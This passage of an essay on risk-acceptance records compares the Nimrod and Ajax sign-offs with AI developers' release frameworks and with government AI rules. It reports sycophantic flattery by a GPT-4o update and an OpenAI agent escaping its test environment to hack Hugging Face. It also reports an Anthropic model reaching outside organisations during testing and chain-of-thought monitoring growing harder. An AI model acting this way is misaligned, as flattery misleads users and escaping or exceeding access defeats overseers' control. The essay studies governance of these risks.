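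A reviewer who judges the process without having been there has to reconstruct it from documents, which people can produce without doing the thinking. Checking only that the file contains a test report would reward the paperwork, so the reviewer also has to ask what the signer learned from each test and what changed as a result.

### How safety work turns into paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power made this argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot inspect everything a hospital or university does, so they inspect its systems for checking itself. Its managers then arrange the work to leave a trail that is easy to audit, whether or not the work gets better. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power added that professionals increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations, for example by hedging their advice with so many disclaimers that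 nobody can blame them for it. Power argues from interpretation and examples and does not measure how often this happens.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply a similar idea to industrial safety. They call an organisation's safety activities "safety work" and the prevention of injuries "the safety of work". They argue that safety work is mainly a performance and contributes only partly to preventing injuries. *Smoke screen safety*, a critical blog post, lists their four kinds of safety work: affirming that the company values safety, proving its safety to outsiders, following safety rules and procedures, and changing the workplace itself. For the invented pump with the weak seal, these might be a speech by the site director, a certificate for the insurer, a weekly checklist and a leak detector. Only the detector can stop the pump by itself, although the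 checklist helps if someone acts on it.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) observed safety staff at work and found that they concentrated on the first three kinds of safety work, struggled to get the workplace itself changed, and often could not state the purpose of their tasks. Managers' production goals took priority over the staff's advice. These findings show why a full calendar of safety meetings is poor evidence that a plant is safe, although the first three kinds still have some use, since an outsider cannot approve a plant without some proof.

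### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire protection. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, traced the danger to design changes made decades earlier. His inquiry also led to Britain's system of military duty holders.

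A safety case that should have caught the danger already existed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they were gathering support for a conclusion they had already reached.

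Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the participants had signed off the supposedly finished case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. They had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base had helped to write the case, and few there knew it existed. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that QinetiQ had approved BAE's work without reading its reports. The case therefore had an independent signature even though nobody outside BAE had checked its argument.

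Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote very long safety cases, partly to justify the bill. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring how the parts had aged. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure, but not whether the argument was right. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

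Yet Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended making them short enough to read and renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong. The services would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. These changes address the failures he found. A new name alone would do little, but a mechanic who deals with fuel leaks is more likely than an outside consultant to question a claim that leaks are rare.

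### Ajax

Ajax is a tracked armoured vehicle made by General Dynamics, and the British Army has ordered 589 vehicles from the Ajax family. Noise and vibration had been problems for years. An earlier inquiry, Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023), examined how the programme had gone wrong. According to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*, senior officials and ministers were surprised to learn in late 2020 and early 2021 how much risk the programme carried.

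In November 2025 the army was ready to declare "initial operating capability", which would let it send an Ajax squadron on operations. Given this history, the responsible minister, Luke Pollard, asked for written confirmation first. The head of the army and the acting head of defence procurement replied that the evidence showed Ajax to be "demonstrably safe to operate", according to Forces News' *Head of the Army told me Ajax was safe to operate*. Pollard approved the declaration.

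On 22 November, soldiers using Ajax on an exercise reported symptoms of noise and vibration injury. The army stopped the exercise, and Pollard paused the vehicle's use in training (Pollard, 2025). Of the 35 soldiers who reported symptoms, two had problems unrelated to Ajax, according to *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026). None needed hospital treatment.

Several inquiries followed. Markson reports that the first, in January 2026, found that the officials' advice had accurately described Ajax as safe to operate but had left out some known risks, particularly past vibration injuries. People had raised problems that were not escalated far enough. Pollard withdrew the declaration, and the official who led the programme left the role.

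Army investigators then found no single cause. Pollard (2026) told Parliament that noise and vibration had been below the legal limits, but that some vehicles had incorrectly tensioned tracks or loose or missing bolts. Cold, poor air inside the vehicles and uneven training probably contributed too. *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports that a panel of 51 experts made 41 recommendations and agreed that Ajax is safe if crews operate and maintain it within the correct limits.

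Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in large government projects, published the most critical review on 30 November 2026. Felstead's *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (2026) quotes his finding that the vehicle was well short of the quality needed for operations when the army declared it ready. It was unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, and that he instead blamed optimism, poor communication and failures to listen and to check.

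The written assurance had several features that Lerner and Tetlock warn about in their review. Felstead reports that Pollard asked for it the day before the declaration. By then the people he asked could guess which answer would let the announcement go ahead, and some had probably already supported the announcement. The question also invited a yes-or-no answer. "Safe to operate" may have been defensible for a well-maintained vehicle with a trained crew, but it was misleading about the vehicles soldiers actually had.

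A full acceptance record would have been harder to sign carelessly. It would have listed the earlier injuries, estimated how many more to expect, and made the declaration conditional on track tension, bolts and time spent in the vehicle. It would also have given the soldiers and engineers who had raised problems a place to record their dissent. This would not guarantee a better decision, since the people filling in the record could still be too optimistic. But the record would have shown Pollard that the vehicle's safety depended on maintenance, and he could have asked who was checking it.

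The government has since promised that different named people in the army will be responsible for operating Ajax and for maintaining it, so that a commander who wants to use a vehicle cannot overlook its condition. Pollard said the idea came from aviation.

### What the papers are good for afterwards

Defenders of sign-off can point out that investigators learned all this largely from the paperwork. *The Nimrod Review* drew on thousands of documents, and Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. The safety case listed unresolved hazards, which showed that it was unfinished. With Ajax, reviewers could compare a signed statement with what people in the programme knew at the time, and they reported within two months of the exercise. By contrast, the NRC had left GAO no record of its decisive meeting on the Davis-Besse reactor.

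A sign-off record is useful even if nobody thinks harder before signing, because it lets investigators tell whether the signer ignored a warning or never received it. A signer who ignored a warning may need replacing, but if the warning never arrived, the organisation has to fix how it passes on bad news.

However, knowing who signed does not ensure that anyone fixes the problem. Simcock found many of the same faults that Sheldon had reported three years earlier, even though all the programme's leaders had changed in between. This suggested to him that the causes lay more in the organisation's culture and systems than in a few people's poor decisions. If he is right, dismissing the people who signed would not have protected the soldiers.

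Using the papers to assign blame can also make engineers less candid in what they write. An engineer who expects lawyers to read a doubt may mention it only in conversation, leaving no record for the signer or a later investigator. US law partly addresses this problem in transport accidents by barring NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages, so that the board can look for causes without deciding who should pay. A similar rule for engineers' written warnings would protect the people who raise doubts, while the signer would still have to answer for the decision.

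## How AI developers decide to release a model

After testing a new model, an AI company decides for itself whether the remaining risk is small enough to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, each publish the procedure their staff follow. These procedures focus on very large harms, such as those from biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

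### Anthropic

The third main version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It no longer includes the company's earlier promise of safeguards that would keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit to implementing all of them alone.

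Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of setting a fixed limit. In the report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The FDA similarly weighs a drug's benefits against its risks.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, then colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its release plans. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other developers.

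Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two signers. It has also become less strict about who checks the draft. The February edition called for "separate internal reviewers", while the July edition (version 3.4) requires internal feedback but doesn't specify that it come from separate reviewers.

A Risk Report covers many models at once, so somebody considers their combined risk, which programmes that accept hazards one at a time can easily miss. But the report may come long after a release. Each report covers models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model the day after that date and publishes the next report six months after the first, the model could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release only if the new model is significantly more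 capable than those it has already analysed. For a much riskier model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis. The US defence standard, by contrast, requires someone to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, even in a test.

Anthropic has also relaxed requirements that it had failed to meet. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one group of tests was not designed to establish a required safety margin (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new edition of the policy extended the deadline from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

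Anthropic's argument for the longer deadline, that frequent testing left its staff too little time to test well, was reasonable. At NASA, however, a project that rewrites a safety requirement it cannot meet must treat the change as a risk acceptance. Anthropic does require wider agreement to change its policy than to approve an ordinary Risk Report, because the board must approve the change after consulting the trust.

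### OpenAI

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about who accepts the risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". That person is an acceptance authority, as defence engineers use the term.

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area OpenAI defines two levels of ability. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a new pathogen. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

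OpenAI staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report must assess the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both reports and can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive may overrule the group or decide without it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms. Unlike a NASA technical authority, the group cannot force a disputed decision up to someone more senior. However, a committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

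OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not specify an acceptable probability. Suppose its staff estimated that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that killed 5,000 people. Britain's nuclear regulator would call that risk unacceptable in a power station, because its threshold for accidents with 100 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. The same risk would meet HSE's more general criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with 50 or more deaths. Two members of the advisory group could therefore agree on the estimate and still disagree about whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

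In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California law and the EU's code of practice for AI. It covers accidents and attacks that kill more than 50 people or cost at least $1 billion, a much lower threshold than in the older framework. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework is still the foundation of its approach.

The newer document adds a requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. A good acceptance record needs this information, and the invented pump's record had a similar entry. OpenAI also says it will not release a model whose residual risk is too high until further safeguards have reduced that risk. The document assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, and refers readers to the older framework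 for how OpenAI makes release decisions.

### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains a step called "risk acceptance determination". Staff first test whether a model has reached a critical capability level, at which it could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards, or a lower "tracked" level for less severe harm. A model that has reached neither counts as acceptable. If a model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

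Google does not say whether this function is a person or a committee, or how senior it is. The framework's governance section is three sentences long. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes its stricter security standard but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each kind of dangerous model, but staff can accept less if that matches what other companies do for similar models, or if they think the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks. The rule itself allows this, so they don't need a waiver. Not requiring one avoids paperwork when a precaution would achieve little, but it also removes the step where someone would have to justify an exception.

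Google's rules on misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack, require safeguards to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own employees from misusing a model. Its rules on the danger that a model itself undermines human control also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

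| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The benefits justify the risks | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, in proportion to the danger |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person | An unnamed governance function |
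| Who else must agree | The board and trust, if comparison with other developers plays a major role | Nobody, but the board can reverse the decision | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | Risk Reports, with a notice of each redaction | Test results, reasons for the release and a description of safeguards, sometimes redacted | Model cards and safety reports |
| Record of dissent | Internal comments go to the signers, board and trust | The advisory group's decision and reasons, with no provision for minority opinions | No provision |
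| If the criterion is not met | No automatic halt; Anthropic promises delays in certain competitive situations | No release; at the Critical level, no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No external release |

None of the three sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Their capability levels are more like requirements than tolerability criteria, since they trigger extra work once a model can do something dangerous. Omitting a maximum is sensible while probability estimates are so poor, but it leaves the final decision about how much risk is acceptable almost entirely to the signer.

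### How the written procedures score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The paper also found that companies generally did not set numerical limits on risk or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

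These scores measure what companies had written by 2025, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its documents. All three developers have since published new material, but some of the gaps remain. An executive risk officer and an internal audit department are standard in industries such as banking. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to an executive risk officer, but helps run the policy and also approves releases, so the role is not independent of the release decision.

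The three documents also do not describe a permanent internal audit department that checks release decisions. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI and Google review their own frameworks at least once a year. Reviews of this kind could have the same flaw as the audits of British military safety cases, which checked only the procedure.

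### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained why it released the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

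Like the engineers who doubted Starliner, the testers were relying on judgement, while the people who favoured release had numbers. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgements block a release even when the measurements look good. That is the right lesson, but the promise gives testers no formal right to have their objection recorded or to appeal.

Users could see the flattery, but they know about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to publish them. OpenAI attributed the release decision to the company and did not name who made it. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days before the release, would not have helped much because flattery is not one of the dangers it covers.

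### Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI faced a far more dangerous release in 2026 with its model Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the forthcoming model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had also recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

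The company therefore knew the model was dangerous and said so before release. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI also reported that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, had become substantially harder to monitor. This weakened a safeguard that OpenAI was expanding at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

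Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This requirement does not clearly apply to a model that only might be Critical, which is how OpenAI described Astra in August. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. If it did the same with Astra, the halt would begin when there was first serious doubt about whether the model was Critical, rather than at the final classification.

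OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was rewriting the framework in August, but the 1 September announcement still linked to its 2025 post about it. Revising a safety standard while finishing the model it covers would raise the suspicion that the standard was being changed to fit the model, even if every change was an improvement. OpenAI can answer that nobody could have written detailed safeguards for such a model years in advance, but that is a reason to publish the new standard before applying it.

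It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who assess these risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Under OpenAI's framework, the decision to release Astra belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. OpenAI published a long report on the model's tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research. The public can learn much more from it than passengers could learn about the 737 MAX between its two crashes. But the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the public might not find out if the group had advised against a release.

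### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the research threshold

One danger Anthropic tracks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that new risks appear faster than anyone can manage them. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for this danger. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy did not require one. Two weeks later, however, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including the threshold.

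The new threshold was a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, which multiplies their effective computing power by 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective computing power by 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI does not cross the threshold if it keeps overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

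Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and outsiders must rely largely on the evidence the company chooses to publish to check that decision.

Anthropic can still release a model that crosses the threshold. Under the July policy, it promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. The first condition is hard to meet in a close race, and the second depends on information that competitors may keep secret. Outside review is a more certain consequence. If a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer an almost complete version and ask for a public assessment within 30 days.

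Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report for reasons including trade secrets, privacy and public safety. Public safety is a legitimate reason, since some evidence about a danger could help people cause it, but readers must then trust Anthropic about the parts they can't see. Anthropic has to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, and an external reviewer may publish disagreements with the report. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full text of each report. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to give it to all staff with ordinary clearance, but the company narrowed access because some of the information was so sensitive.

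Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve its Risk Reports. This makes responsibility clearer than at Google, where an outsider cannot tell from the framework who makes the decision. Approving a Risk Report is still less specific than signing off on a particular release, because one approval can cover several models and months of decisions.

### Models kept inside the company

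A company that decides not to release a model can still use it. Employees who run a powerful model to write code or do research may lose control of it, which could harm people outside the company.

While only employees use a model, they are the people most likely to notice that it is dangerous. Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, and OpenAI's can raise concerns and ask for a summary of a model's test results. But a channel for reporting breaches is poorly suited to an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous even though the company has followed every rule.

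Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose much greater risks than models it has already reported on, and OpenAI applies its newer framework to some internal uses. A company that withholds a model from release but keeps using it has still accepted a risk, and the people who might be harmed know even less about that risk than they would after a public launch.

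## What governments require to be recorded about AI risk decisions

OpenAI wrote its newer framework to comply with California law and an EU code of practice. Both require developers to write down their reasoning about dangerous models, but they differ in who can read it. The US government has separate rules for the AI its own agencies use.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign the Code must always consider four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

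The Code uses the language of risk acceptance. Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

A developer must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer sets a tier requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 40 per cent of a set of expert virology tasks, and its new model solves 33 per cent. If past tests underestimated models by 5 points, and better tools could add 4 more after release, the model might reach 42 per cent, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier. But the Code does not fix the size of the margin, so another developer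 could allow only 3 points and place the same model below the tier.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This is stricter on paper than the US defence standard, which lets a sufficiently senior official accept any risk, but the developer sets its own acceptable level and can express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate".

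Measure 7.2 covers the written reasons. The developer must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that contains:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision

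If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 working days late, but it must still immediately send its reasons for going ahead.

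Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk across the company. The Code presumes that a large developer complies if a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates, another executive supports and monitors them, and an audit function checks the risk management and reports to the board. The monitoring executive must not run the work that creates the risks.

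Under the Code, a developer has named risk owners, and the people who monitor risk are separate from those who build products. But unlike a NASA technical authority, the executive who monitors risk has no power to block a release or refer it to someone more senior. The Code also does not specify who must make the final decision or require that person's signature. A developer could describe how it decided by writing that "senior leadership approved the release after reviewing the evidence". The Code encourages staff to challenge decisions but does not require the report to include their objections.

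### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET also considers the safety chapter far more demanding than industry practice at the time.

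The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require safeguards and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if the discussions fail.

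The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended.

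The office's first hard case involved two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both developers handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

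Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code's wording supports a broad reading, since Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale. But a voluntary code probably cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not. If the research exemption applies, the EU's strongest requirement for written reasons would not cover some of the most dangerous work, which takes place before release.

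### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

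The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop at a measured level of danger than a promise to "take appropriate steps." The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

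New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law but differs on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also lets the state's financial regulator write detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so its requirements could grow without a new law.

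| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | A framework and other risk documents |
| What the government receives | The full report, with reasons for going ahead | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | A disclosure statement, including information on ownership |
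| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours in most cases |
| Must a named person sign for the risk? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. In California, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably not be reportable there, unless the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis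 shows that legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also reduced the maximum penalty, which was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. California's fine may still matter to a company that fears bad publicity or lawsuits, but it is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a leading model a month earlier.

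An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's law requires developers to file a statement disclosing who owns them, which does not show who approved a model. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) fines developers $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement and requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed.

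A New York bill from May 2026 would add outside verification to the RAISE Act, and Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September two US senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, proposed a federal AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million.

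In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful court challenge or an act of Congress could remove the duty to publish.

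### When US agencies waive their own AI safeguards

Federal agencies face stricter paperwork requirements for using some AI than developers face for releasing it. The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep it under human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal.

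An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, from an assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency tracks its waivers, reports them to the budget office and publishes a summary of each with its justification.

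Suppose a disaster agency wants to use a model to decide which flooded households get emergency housing first. Full testing would take six weeks, while families slept in cars. The chief AI officer could waive the testing and record why. A careful officer would also add compensating measures, such as setting an end date for the waiver and having staff check every refusal by hand.

Waiving a practice because it would make people less safe should reduce the risk. Waiving one to protect critical operations may increase the risk, which the chief AI officer then accepts on behalf of the people affected. NASA would require those people or their representatives to agree, but the chief AI officer only has to coordinate with other officials. The officer is also responsible for both granting waivers and promoting AI within the agency, two jobs that the Columbia board wanted to keep apart.

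Each agency publishes its own summaries, so anyone who wants a government-wide total of waivers has to add them up. That total would be hard to interpret. An agency may report no waivers because it follows every practice, because it decided that a system is not high-impact, or because it is running the system as a small pilot. The memorandum exempts pilots from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Auditors would learn more from the systems an agency left out of the high-impact category than from the waiver count alone.

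### The defence department's preference for speed

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum on military AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The memorandum also calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

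It treats security authorisations, testing and certification as possible obstacles, and sets up a group that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. Many of the department's safety procedures are not required by statute. For example, the rule that a suitably senior official must accept a weapon system's risk before anyone is exposed to it comes from department policy. The group could therefore, in principle, waive the requirement to record a risk acceptance as well as the tests behind it.

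Hegseth's argument has some force, because soldiers may die if an adversary fields better AI first, and some of the department's approvals may add months without making anything safer. But whether delay is riskier than early release depends on the system. Delay might be the greater risk for a model that summarises supply reports, because a clerk will correct its mistakes, but the smaller risk for one that selects targets, which can kill the wrong people within seconds.

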